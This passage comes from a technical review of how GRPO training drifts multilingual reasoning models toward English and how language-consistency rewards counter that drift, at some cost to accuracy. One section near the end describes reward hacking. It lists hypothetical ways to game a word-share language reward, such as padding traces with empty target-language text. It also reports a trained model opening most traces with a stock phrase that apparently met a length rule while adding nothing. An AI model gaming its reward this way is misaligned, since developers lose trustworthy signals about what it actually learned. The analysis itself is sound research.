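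Training can also use the variety, because a program can pick out the correct answers. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called polyGRPO. For each question, the model produces five rollouts. One prompt leaves the language open, and the other four each ask for a randomly chosen language. The reward depends on the correctness of the answer and the required format, but not on the language. The comparison model received the same multilingual questions but produced only English rollouts.

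After training, Wu and colleagues let both models choose their own language. With Qwen2.5-7B, polyGRPO averaged 75.9% across the languages of MGSM, against 73.0% for English-only GRPO. On the English questions alone, it scored 94.0% against 90.4%. Across four test sets, the average gain on English questions was 3.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 with a Llama 3 model. Because the experiment changed which languages were available in training, it supports the idea that variety helps the model find better solutions. It is less clear how best to mix the languages. Requiring a specific language in every rollout sharply lowered the accuracy of two smaller Qwen models, while using only open-language rollouts helped one model size and hurt another.

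The variety of languages gave way to English as training continued. With no reasoning language imposed, the original Qwen2.5-7B reasoned about Thai training questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41% of the time. After one epoch, or pass through the training data, the reasoning traces were 82% Chinese and 17% English. They were 72% English after two epochs and 99.7% English after three. Reasoning about Bengali questions followed a similar path, shifting to Chinese and then almost entirely to English. Wu and colleagues regard the varied early phase as scaffolding for the model's later English reasoning. This suggests that several languages can be useful during training even if the finished model reasons almost entirely in English.

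### How a correctness reward changes the language

This drift follows from how GRPO compares rollouts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian question. Four traces are in Ukrainian, and one reaches the right answer. The other four are in English, and three reach the right answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the language.

Four of the eight attempts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Every correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

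| Reasoning language | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 1 × (+1) | 3 × (−1) | −2 |
| English | 3 × (+1) | 1 × (−1) | +2 |

The update raises the probability of the one correct Ukrainian trace, so the model can still get better at reasoning in Ukrainian. But it also makes three other Ukrainian traces less likely and three English traces more likely. On balance, the model becomes more likely to start its next attempt in English.

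For two languages, the sum of the advantages of the English rollouts is

$$S_E = \frac{n_E \, n_U}{G\,\sigma}\,(\bar{r}_E - \bar{r}_U)$$

Here $n_E$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of English and Ukrainian rollouts, $G$ is their total, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar{r}_E$ and $\bar{r}_U$ are the mean rewards in each language. The Ukrainian sum is $-S_E$. In the example, $S_E = (4 \times 4)/(8 \times 0.5) \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 2$.

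In general, the language with the higher mean reward becomes more common. Training favors neither language if attempts in both succeed equally often, or if all the rollouts in a group are in the same language. This is an approximation, since clipping, trace length and what the model learns from other questions also affect the outcome. Drift can reinforce itself because, as long as English attempts succeed more often, each update makes them more common in later groups, until hardly any Ukrainian attempts remain for comparison.

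### Collapse on Ukrainian and Korean problems

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) named cross-lingual collapse and measured it during training. The study translated GSM8K, the English set of school arithmetic problems from which MGSM comes, into five languages and trained small models on the translations using GRPO with a correctness reward. It tracked the language of the traces by removing the mathematics and calculating the share of the remaining words in the prompt language's script.

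The clearest case was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian problems. Its accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words fell to 0.3%. Both changes happened mostly between steps 100 and 250. By the end, 96.8% of the words were English. The paper gives two starting values for the Ukrainian share, 82.9% and 97.9%. The lower one fits better with the English share, which started at 16%, but the Ukrainian share fell almost to zero in either case.

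The outcome varied widely between models and languages. The table shows GSM8K results for three models. OLMo 2 is an English-focused model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Qwen model is Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Model | Prompt language | Accuracy after training (change) | Words in the prompt language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Ukrainian | 45.2% (+37.8) | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Thai | 29.7% (+27.2) | 81.7% → 1.4% |
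| OLMo 2 1B | Japanese | 52.6% (+45.4) | 86.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 70.9% (+17.1) | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 74.6% (+16.3) | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Japanese | 62.6% (+6.6) | 97.0% → 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 39.7% (+4.9) | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 68.3% (+31.7) | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Japanese | 43.1% (+7.5) | 96.5% → 95.8% |

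OLMo 2 collapsed in all three languages. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen did the reverse, so the amount of text available in a language cannot fully explain the collapse. Llama's accuracy rose almost as much in Thai, where the traces stayed mostly Thai, as in Ukrainian, so a large gain in accuracy is possible without a switch to English. Model size alone does not prevent collapse. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model collapsed in Chinese and Korean, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept over 90% of its words in the prompt language in both.

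Training on harder problems can shift a model toward English even when training on easier ones does not. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean on that benchmark, with 43.1% accuracy. A second run of the same length added about 7,000 harder problems translated into Korean. After that run, the Korean share on GSM8K was 14.5%, with 47.5% accuracy. On MATH500, the second run had a Korean share of 2.1%, compared with 86.5% in the first, and an accuracy of 46.7%, compared with 27.1%.

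The paper argues that harder problems widen the gap between the model's success in English and in Korean, which pushes the model further towards English. The harder set also added new material, but that alone did not cause the switch. After SFT on Korean solutions to the same problems, the same model still wrote 96.8% of its words on GSM8K in Korean, but it scored only 30.9% on MATH500.

Further runs on Ukrainian problems changed the conditions for drift one at a time.

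| Llama 3.2 3B trained on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Less random sampling of rollouts (temperature 0.8) | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Mostly English rollouts discarded and replaced | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |

Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word. Lowering it made the model less likely to start reasoning in English, so training had fewer successful English rollouts to reinforce. Discarding English rollouts had a similar effect. These runs are the best evidence that collapse depends on English rollouts appearing in training, because the correctness reward stayed the same and only the rollouts available for training changed.

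The run with a language reward ended with accuracy 8.4 points below the run without one, but still 8.7 points above where the model started before training. It therefore kept about half of the gain while reasoning mostly in Ukrainian. The rest of the gain seems to have depended on English, at least for this model on these problems.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also offers a less convincing argument for the role of English. After a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model collapsed, it could also solve in English 95.7% of the problems it solved in Chinese, which the paper takes as a sign that the model was using its English ability for both. But this figure was already 93.7% before training. The share of problems that the model could solve only in English changed much more, falling from 35.8% to 9.9%.

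### Why Greek reasoning survived

The Greek study found no such drift. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used SFT to train a Qwen model to reason in Greek about Greek questions, then trained it further with RLVR. The RLVR reward did not depend on the language of the trace, yet 98.2% of the traces still counted as Greek afterwards, about the same as before.

The training was strong enough to change other behaviour. Before RLVR, 24% of answers were not in the requested format, compared with 2.5% afterwards. A control run with random rewards showed no such improvement. The model also became 9.1 points more likely to follow an explicit instruction to reason in English, so it could still do so.

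The GRPO rule may explain why this differs from the Ukrainian result. A model drifts towards English only if it produces English rollouts and they succeed more often than the others. After SFT, the Greek model rarely produced any. If 2% of its traces were not Greek, and these were spread evenly over the questions, only about 15% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one. English reasoning probably also had little accuracy advantage, since the best model trained on Greek traces scored 76.5% on 1,000 Greek questions, against 77.2% for the original model, which reasoned mostly in English.

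Before Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, English already made up 16% of its words, and it solved about 80% of the problems in English but only 54% in Ukrainian. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a wider gap, solving 74% in English and 35% in Ukrainian, but less than 1% of its words were English, and it did not collapse. This supports the view that a gap in ability has little effect if the model hardly ever attempts problems in English.

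SFT alone does not provide this protection. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also tests a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's output. Its share of Korean fell steeply during GRPO training on Korean GSM8K. The protection seems to depend on whether the SFT examples contain reasoning in the prompt language, as the Greek ones did.

The explanation is an inference from separate experiments, with models that differ in size, design and training data. The share of English words also only roughly indicates how many rollouts are in English, because 16% could mean a few English traces or a little English in each one. In the Korean runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B began with only about 1% English words and kept reasoning in Korean through 2,000 steps on school arithmetic, but not when the training included harder problems. A model reasoning in Greek might also switch languages under similar conditions.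 A direct test would give SFT in the prompt language to only one of two copies of a model, then train both with the same RLVR on increasingly hard problems.

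## Language-consistency rewards: what they pay for and what they achieve

A language-consistency reward works against the drift towards English by giving a reasoning trace in the required language a higher score than an equally correct one in English. Whether this is enough to change the language the model reasons in depends on the size of the reward, whether wrong answers can also receive it, and how often the model used the required language before the reward was introduced.

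### DeepSeek's reward

DeepSeek introduced its reward to deal with the mixing of Chinese and English in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as the share of the words in a trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A 200-word trace with 10 words in another language therefore scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards in both rounds of reinforcement learning. A trace could receive it even if its final answer was wrong.

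This formula penalizes light mixing only slightly. The Chinese traces that Li and colleagues examined from QwQ-32B-Preview were about 4% English, so a typical one would lose about 0.04 in reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, mixing makes up for that loss if it raises accuracy by four percentage points.

DeepSeek also compared training with and without the reward (an ablation) and reports a "slight degradation" in performance with it. It kept the reward because people prefer consistent traces and find them more readable. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), suggests that the original mixing occurred because the base model's training data were mostly Chinese and English.

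### Stopping the mixing or matching the user

The target language in DeepSeek's formula could be either the language of the question or English for every question. Both would discourage language mixing, but only the first would give someone who asks in Greek a reasoning trace in Greek.

DeepSeek-R1's training included the language-consistency reward, yet when Qi and colleagues asked it to reason in Japanese, it mostly reasoned in Chinese. A trace entirely in Chinese contains no mixing, but it doesn't help a user who wanted Japanese.

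Two later models also used language-consistency rewards: Magistral, from the French company Mistral AI (2025), and MAI-Thinking-1, from Microsoft (2026). According to Jinnai, both rewards were meant to suppress switching between languages, not to make the model reason in a particular language. Zhang and colleagues built a version of Magistral's reward to compare with their own, and it gives a small bonus when the response is in the language of the question. This version does not fit Jinnai's description well, because the bonus steers the model towards the user's language as well as discouraging mixing. Magistral's reward may well have served both purposes. Jinnai does not explain how Microsoft calculated the reward for MAI-Thinking-1.

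### Three ways to combine language and correctness

For a single rollout, let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Let $\ell$ be 1 if the trace is in the required language and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the size of the language bonus. Developers have combined these in three main ways.

An additive reward pays the bonus whether or not the answer is right:

$$r_{\text{add}} = c + b\,\ell$$

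DeepSeek's reward is of this kind, except that it replaces the yes-or-no value $\ell$ with a share of words.

A gated reward pays the bonus only for a right answer:

$$r_{\text{gate}} = c\,(1 + b\,\ell)$$

Dobler and colleagues rewarded language and format only when the answer was correct. A correct answer scored 1, and the rollout could then score another 0.5 for its language and 0.5 for its format. In their early experiments with low-resource languages, training had collapsed or overfit to the format reward, and this arrangement avoided both problems.

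A conjunctive reward pays nothing unless every condition holds at once. With $f$ equal to 1 when the format is right,

$$r_{\text{conj}} = c\,\ell\,f$$

*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a training method called LANG, which requires both the trace and the answer to be in the language of the question.

The eight attempts at a Ukrainian question from the previous section show how the reward designs differ. One of the four Ukrainian traces and three of the four English traces reach the right answer. Training makes Ukrainian reasoning more common relative to English if the Ukrainian traces have the higher mean reward.

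| Design | Mean reward, Ukrainian | Mean reward, English | Ukrainian gains if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.25 | 0.75 | never |
| Additive | 0.25 + b | 0.75 | b > 0.5 |
| Gated | 0.25 × (1 + b) | 0.75 | b > 2 |
| Conjunctive | 0.25 | 0 | always |

The gated bonus has to be four times as large as the additive one because only one Ukrainian trace in four collects it.

More generally, let $p_U$ and $p_E$ be the success rates of the Ukrainian and English traces. The additive mean for Ukrainian is $p_U + b$, which exceeds $p_E$ when

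$$b > p_E - p_U$$

The gated mean is $p_U(1+b)$, which exceeds $p_E$ when

$$b > \frac{p_E - p_U}{p_U} = \frac{p_E}{p_U} - 1$$

Under the conjunctive design, English traces earn nothing, so Ukrainian gains whenever $p_U > 0$.

An additive bonus must thus exceed the difference between the success rates, while the required size of a gated bonus depends on their ratio. On an easy problem with success rates of 90% in English and 80% in Ukrainian, the thresholds are similar, at 0.1 for an additive bonus and 0.125 for a gated one. On a hard problem with rates of 30% and 5%, an additive bonus must exceed 0.25 and a gated one must exceed 5. A gated bonus is therefore weakest on the problems where a model has the most reason to use English.

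The advantage of a gate is that it never rewards fluent Ukrainian reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. With an additive bonus of 1, a wrong answer reached in Ukrainian gets the same reward as a right answer reached in English, and with a larger bonus it gets more. The conjunctive design also avoids this, but it gives zero reward to both a right answer reached in English and a wrong answer reached in Ukrainian, so training discourages both equally.

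In Dobler and colleagues' scheme, a correct, well-formatted rollout receives a reward of 2 if it is in the prompt language and 1.5 if it is in any other. This favors the prompt language over English when the model's success rate in the prompt language is more than three quarters of its rate in English. They started every task at its lowest difficulty and made it harder only once the model was getting more than 70% of recent attempts right. This probably kept the two success rates close enough for the bonus to work, although they did not test that explanation.

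These conditions give the direction of a single update. They don't predict the outcome of a whole run, because success rates differ between questions and change during training. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small bonus can have the same effect as a large one. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, four in each language, and the additive bonus is 0.1. The rewards are 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each Ukrainian trace has an advantage of +1 and each English one −1. A bonus of 10 would give the same advantages. Under the additive design, questions that the model always or never solves can therefore shift its language even if the bonus is far below the threshold for the other questions. A gated bonus has this effect only when every attempt is right.

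### Comparing rewards on one model

Zhang and colleagues compared several rewards in their work on M-Thinker, a set of models trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. They started from two models that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained these models in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and tested them on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages.

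Their own reward is stricter than a bonus because a response in the wrong language scores −1 even if its answer is right. A response in the right language scores 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, plus up to 1 more for following the model's English reasoning on the same problem. Unlike the conjunctive design, this rule rewards using the right language even when the answer is wrong, since 0 is better than −1.

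The table gives the rewards and the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over the five training languages. It leaves out the extra reward for following English reasoning. A response is "matching" if the detector found only the prompt language in both the trace and the answer.

| Reward | Wrong, other language | Right, other language | Wrong, prompt language | Right, prompt language | Matching | Accuracy |
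|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Small additive bonus | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| Large additive bonus | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| Strict penalty | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 99.2% | 31.7% |

The small bonus, modelled on Magistral's, had no visible effect on the reasoning language. By the rule above, it should favour the prompt language only where the success rates are within about 11 percentage points of each other, because 0.1 is a ninth of 0.9. The gap was probably wider. Before this training, the model scored 46.3% on English questions and averaged 19.2% in the five training languages, though these scores are grouped by prompt language, not reasoning language.

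The simple rule fails for the large bonus. A difference of 1 between the languages should outweigh any gap in success rates short of 100 points, yet only 39% of responses were in the right language. The model may have learned to match some languages and never the others. After SFT, it responded in the language of the question about half the time for French and Portuguese, almost never for Japanese, and never for Korean. If training had brought French and Portuguese almost to 100% and left the other three near zero, the average would be just under 40%. Zhang and colleagues don't break this result down by language, so this explanation is a guess.

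The small bonus worked much better for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 76.0% of responses matching and 56.6% accuracy. The strict penalty raised matching to 99.3% and left accuracy about the same, at 55.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stronger model can follow a strict language rule without losing more accuracy than it would under a soft one.

The results compare the finished M-Thinker models, trained with the reward for following English reasoning, with the models they started from. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions had two rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the 4-billion-parameter version had one.

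| Model | Matching, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.0% → 99.5% | 34.8% → 42.7% |
| 4B | 0.0% → 99.7% | 77.5% → 71.6% |
| 7B | 8.3% → 98.3% | 58.6% → 63.7% |

All three models reached near-complete language consistency, which is a strong result. The team also tested the two distilled models on PolyMath, where language matching in the training languages was 99.3% and 97.5%.

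The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because they are measured against starting models that had not been through this RLVR. After one round of training from the same SFT model on the same questions, M-Thinker-7B scored 57.2%, while the model trained with the correctness reward alone scored 65.9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored 35.6% and 50.0%, respectively. A second round closed much of the gap, but the correctness-only models did not get one. The gains therefore show that a model can learn to match the user's language and become more accurate than it was, but they don't show that it became as accurate as it would have without learning to match.

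The 4-billion-parameter model even became less accurate than it was before training with the new reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Alibaba had already trained it to translate a question into English, reason in English and answer in the user's language, and that the reward disrupted an approach that worked well.

### Languages the model rarely uses

A reward can only strengthen what the model already produces sometimes. If none of the eight rollouts is in Thai, there is no Thai trace to score above the average, however large the bonus.

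Dobler and colleagues applied this as a rule, rewarding native-language reasoning only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were in that language. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, which have had pretraining but no later stages, consistently met this threshold. Most of the finished Qwen3 models met it only for Chinese, as did SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Qwen3-8B also met it for German and Russian. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, seems to have removed most of the variety that a later language reward would need. The reward worked well on the model-language combinations that passed, with 94.9% of traces ending up in the training language.

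At 2.5%, native-language traces are still scarce. If they were spread evenly over the questions, about 18% of groups of eight would contain one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^8 \approx 0.18$$

With 64 questions in each update, about 12 groups are useful. A gated or conjunctive reward also requires the trace to be correct. If a quarter of native-language traces are correct, only about 5% of groups, or three per update, contain a trace that can earn the reward.

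Zhang and colleagues' results with the 7-billion-parameter model fit this account but also show its limits. In the table, the starting share is the share of matching responses after SFT, and the last column refers to the first round of M-Thinker training.

| Training language | Starting share | Small additive bonus | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Portuguese | 21.5% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
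| Japanese | 13.7% | 91.2% | 98.3% |
| Thai | 4.1% | 90.2% | 99.3% |
| Korean | 0.6% | 0.0% | 98.7% |

With the small bonus, four languages rose from small starting shares to at least 90% of responses. Korean, which had by far the lowest starting share at 0.6%, disappeared. But the strict reward raised Korean from that same share to almost 99%, so 2.5% cannot be a general minimum starting share.

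The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Suppose a group has one Korean trace with a wrong answer and seven English traces, four of them with right answers. Under the small bonus, the Korean trace gets 0.1 and the group averages 0.46, so training makes Korean less likely. Under the strict reward, the Korean trace gets 0 and the others get −1. Its advantage is about +2.6, so training strongly reinforces it even though its answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had also selected questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly in the prompt language, which made Korean traces more likely to appear. This selection was not essential, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 99.7% in Korean without it.

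Jinnai met the same obstacle in Japanese. He trained Swallow, the version of Qwen3-8B with further pretraining on Japanese, in three stages:

1. SFT on mathematics and coding examples, with the traces translated into Japanese by GPT-OSS-120B. He stopped early so that the model would develop its own style in later stages instead of copying translated English.
2. GRPO with a permissive additive reward, which gave separate credit for the format, for a Japanese trace and for a correct answer.
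3. GRPO with a strict reward, which required a correct answer in a precise format.

The order matters because a model early in training gets no reward under a strict rule. SFT served a similar purpose before the permissive stage. When Jinnai skipped it, an average of 58% of batches had no variation in reward, so they gave GRPO no training signal. With SFT, the figure stayed below 7%.

Swallow reasoned in Japanese on every question within a few hundred GRPO steps. Jinnai then gave the original Qwen3-8B the same SFT and permissive reward. After 4,000 steps, 6 of 192 sampled traces contained Japanese characters, and the count was the same after 15,000. Japanese appeared only where the task required it, for example when the explanation had to be in Japanese.

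Six in 192 is 3.1%, slightly above Dobler and colleagues' threshold, but an average over all questions can be misleading. GRPO compares only attempts at the same question. If Japanese appears in most attempts at the few questions that request it and in no attempts at the others, few groups contain both Japanese and non-Japanese traces, so the language reward would differ little within most groups. This is an inference from how GRPO works, since Jinnai did not publish the traces' languages by group.

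Jinnai's conclusion that further pretraining on Japanese and a language reward are both necessary is too strong as a general rule. Without further pretraining, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 model went from no matching responses in any of the five languages to 99.6% in Japanese. Their SFT alone had raised Japanese to 68.7%, whereas Qwen3-8B still reasoned in English after Jinnai's SFT. Further pretraining and more effective SFT may each be a way to make Japanese traces appear during training.

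### Supplying the start of the trace

The conjunctive design makes rewards scarcer, because a trace must both be in the right language and reach the right answer to receive one. Fan and colleagues address this by adding hints to the training questions. Each hint is the beginning of a trace in the question's language, written by another model. A rollout that continues from the hint is more likely to stay in that language and reach the right answer.

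In a pilot experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B model that received fixed-length hints throughout training earned higher rewards than one trained with plain GRPO, but it did worse on test questions, which came without hints. Its responses also became longer and much more repetitive.

LANG therefore shortens the hints as training goes on. At step $t$, the share of the trace that it supplies is

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

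The hint starts as the whole trace, shrinks to half of it midway and reaches zero at step $T$. LANG also divides languages into high-, middle- and low-resource groups and tracks how often each group's questions produce a rollout with a positive advantage. Once this happens often enough, LANG stops giving hints to that group, so the model gets hints for longer in languages where it struggles.

Fan and colleagues count a response as a success only if it is both correct and in the prompt language. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-7B over the ten languages of MMATH:

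| Training | Correct and in the prompt language |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| GRPO without a language reward | 3.3% |
| GRPO with a language-consistency reward | 26.3% |
| M-Thinker's method | 24.4% |
| LANG | 28.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any language reward, and the hints add another 2.3 points. This measure counts a correct answer with an English trace as a failure, so the very low score without a language reward doesn't mean the model got worse at mathematics. If language is ignored, the original model already answered 23.8% of the questions correctly.

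### Languages outside the training data

Developers cannot train a model on every language, so it matters whether the model learns to match any user's language or only the languages it was trained on.

M-Thinker's language consistency was good in some languages outside its five training languages and poor in others. After two rounds of training, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the prompt's language 99.4% of the time for Spanish, 100% for Vietnamese and 75.1% for Arabic. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so only 11.0% of the time for Arabic. Both models matched Arabic prompts less often after the second round than after the first, so more training in the five languages did not help with Arabic.

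Dobler and colleagues found that the number of training languages strongly affects which language a model reasons in. If every training question is in Bengali, a model earns the same reward whether it learns to always reason in Bengali or to reason in the prompt's language. On questions in other languages, models trained in a single language reasoned in the training language 51% of the time, in the prompt's language 35% and in English 9%. Models trained on 11 languages consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, even when that language was not used in training.

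### What a language detector lets through

All these rewards depend on a program that counts words or labels a text, so a trace can receive the full reward without being good prose.

Zhang and colleagues checked their detector, langdetect, against human judgement. Raters looked at responses to 20 questions per language from the finished M-Thinker models and noted whether each response switched language at any point. The table compares the raters' findings with the detector's results on all of MMATH.

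| Prompt language | 1.5B: matching (detector) | 1.5B: mixed (raters) | 7B: matching (detector) | 7B: mixed (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 99.9% | 55% | 95.7% | 25% |
| Korean | 98.2% | 45% | 99.4% | 5% |
| Japanese | 99.8% | 30% | 97.9% | 0% |
| French | 99.7% | 15% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Arabic | 11.0% | 80% | 75.1% | 35% |
| Chinese | 92.9% | 0% | 91.0% | 0% |

The detector passed almost every Thai response from the smaller model, although raters found mixing in 11 of 20. But in Arabic, the detector also rejected most of the smaller model's responses. It seems to make the opposite error in Chinese, where it rejected 7% to 9% of responses although raters found no mixing in that language.

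Across all ten languages, raters found mixing in 29% of responses from the smaller model and 7% from the larger one. Zhang and colleagues call the mixing in the smaller model minor and conclude that the detector is reliable enough to guide training. That conclusion seems fair for the larger model, although 20 responses per language is a small sample. The ratings also don't show whether training taught the models to exploit the detector, because nobody rated responses from before training.

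None of the studies here documents a model that learned to exploit a language reward, a behavior usually called reward hacking, but a reward based on the share of words in the target language could be exploited in several ways. Under DeepSeek's formula, a 100-word trace with 10 English words scores 0.90. Adding 100 words of empty commentary in the target language raises the score to 0.95 without removing any English. A model could also restate the question at length in the user's language, or write sentences that follow English word order so closely that a native speaker finds them unnatural. A language detector would accept all of these.

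The nearest documented case involves a different part of the reward. Many traces from Jinnai's finished model open with a stock question about permission, which passes a test for Japanese but contributes nothing to the solution. Across four test sets, 643 of 758 traces (about 85%) began with some version of it, but only 31% did on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Jinnai suspects the cause is a rule in the permissive stage that gave no reward to traces shorter than 10 tokens, which a stock opening would easily satisfy. Training a second copy without the minimum length would test his hypothesis.

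## What reasoning in the user's language costs in accuracy

A language-consistency reward can get a model to write nearly all of its reasoning traces in the user's language, but it may also reduce accuracy. DeepSeek reported only a "slight degradation" for DeepSeek-R1. Other estimates range from no loss to more than 40 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from researchers comparing different things.

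### Defining the cost

Suppose a model answers the same questions in language $L$ twice, reasoning once in English and once in $L$. The cost of native-language reasoning is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$C_L = a_L(\text{English}) - a_L(L)$$

Here $a_L(\text{English})$ is the accuracy on questions in $L$ with English traces, and $a_L(L)$ is the accuracy on the same questions with traces in $L$. If a model answers 68% of Swahili questions correctly with English traces and 56% with Swahili traces, reasoning in Swahili lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

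Measuring the effect of the reasoning language requires keeping the question language fixed, because a model may also understand Swahili less well than English. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that separate the two effects for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. When reasoning in English, the model solved 92.4% of a set of mathematics problems in Chinese and 67.8% of the same problems in Swahili. When reasoning in Swahili, it solved 55.6% of the Swahili problems. Of the 36.8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores, 24.6 points come from changing the question language and 12.2 from changing the reasoning language.

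The loss in accuracy also depends on whether the model was trained to reason in the user's language. Forcing an existing model to reason in Swahili shows how much accuracy a user would lose by requiring it today. A developer deciding how to train a model needs to compare two copies of the same starting model, one trained to reason in English and the other in Swahili. The loss is usually much larger in the forced test.

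### Forcing a model to switch

Qi and colleagues forced models to reason in the user's language by writing the first sentence of the reasoning trace in it. The table compares this method with only asking the models to reason in that language. It covers four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Skywork-OR1 series.

| Model | AIME: traces in the requested language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
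|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| Distilled R1 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled R1 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled R1 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
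| Skywork 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost 8.5 points on AIME, a third of its correct answers.

These figures differ somewhat from the cost defined above. They average over all 121 pairings of 11 question languages with 11 reasoning languages, and no user is likely to want most of those pairings, such as Telugu reasoning about a French question. They also include requests for English reasoning, which the model followed even without the added sentence. Overall, 46.3% of the traces were already in the requested language before that sentence was added, and the share rose by 51.6 points with it. If the whole loss came from traces that changed language, accuracy on those traces fell by about 16 points (8.5 divided by 0.516).

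Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, this depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original correct answers. The points lost did not decline steadily with size. The distilled models lost 2.1, 9.1, 12.8 and 8.5 points in order of size, and the larger Skywork model lost more points than the smaller one. But a model that solves almost no problems has few points to lose. As a share of the original correct answers, the two 32-billion-parameter models lost about a third, and the four smaller models lost between 44% and 52%.

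Accuracy also drops much more on AIME than on MGSM, but this seems to be mostly because more traces changed language on AIME rather than because its problems are harder. The models already used the requested language for most MGSM traces, so the added sentence changed fewer of them. For the larger Skywork model, the share of traces in the requested language rose by 15.5 points on MGSM and 62.9 points on AIME. Dividing the accuracy loss by this increase gives about 0.23 points lost per point of increase on MGSM and 0.24 on AIME. This comparison is rough because the MGSM traces that were not already in the requested language were probably in the languages the model handled worst.

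Accuracy rose in only one case, by 1.5 points for the largest distilled model on MGSM. That model was already using the requested language in nearly all its MGSM traces, so the comparison barely measures the effect of switching languages. It does show that the added sentence need not lower accuracy by itself, at least on easy problems.

### Which models and languages lose most

Tam and colleagues forced the language in both conditions. They began English traces with "Okay" and traces in other languages with a short phrase that the model often used in that language. If the model never reasoned in that language, they borrowed a phrase from another model. This gives a cleaner comparison, although "Okay" was probably a more familiar opening. The table shows the advantage of English reasoning, in percentage points, on translations of the 500 problems in MATH500.

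| Question language | Distilled R1 8B (Llama) | Distilled R1 14B (Qwen) | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.2 | −1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Russian | 19.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Korean | 28.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Spanish | 33.4 | 22.2 | −1.0 | 7.2 |
| Japanese | 42.0 | 21.6 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Telugu | 25.4 | 31.8 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Swahili | 33.2 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 42.8 |

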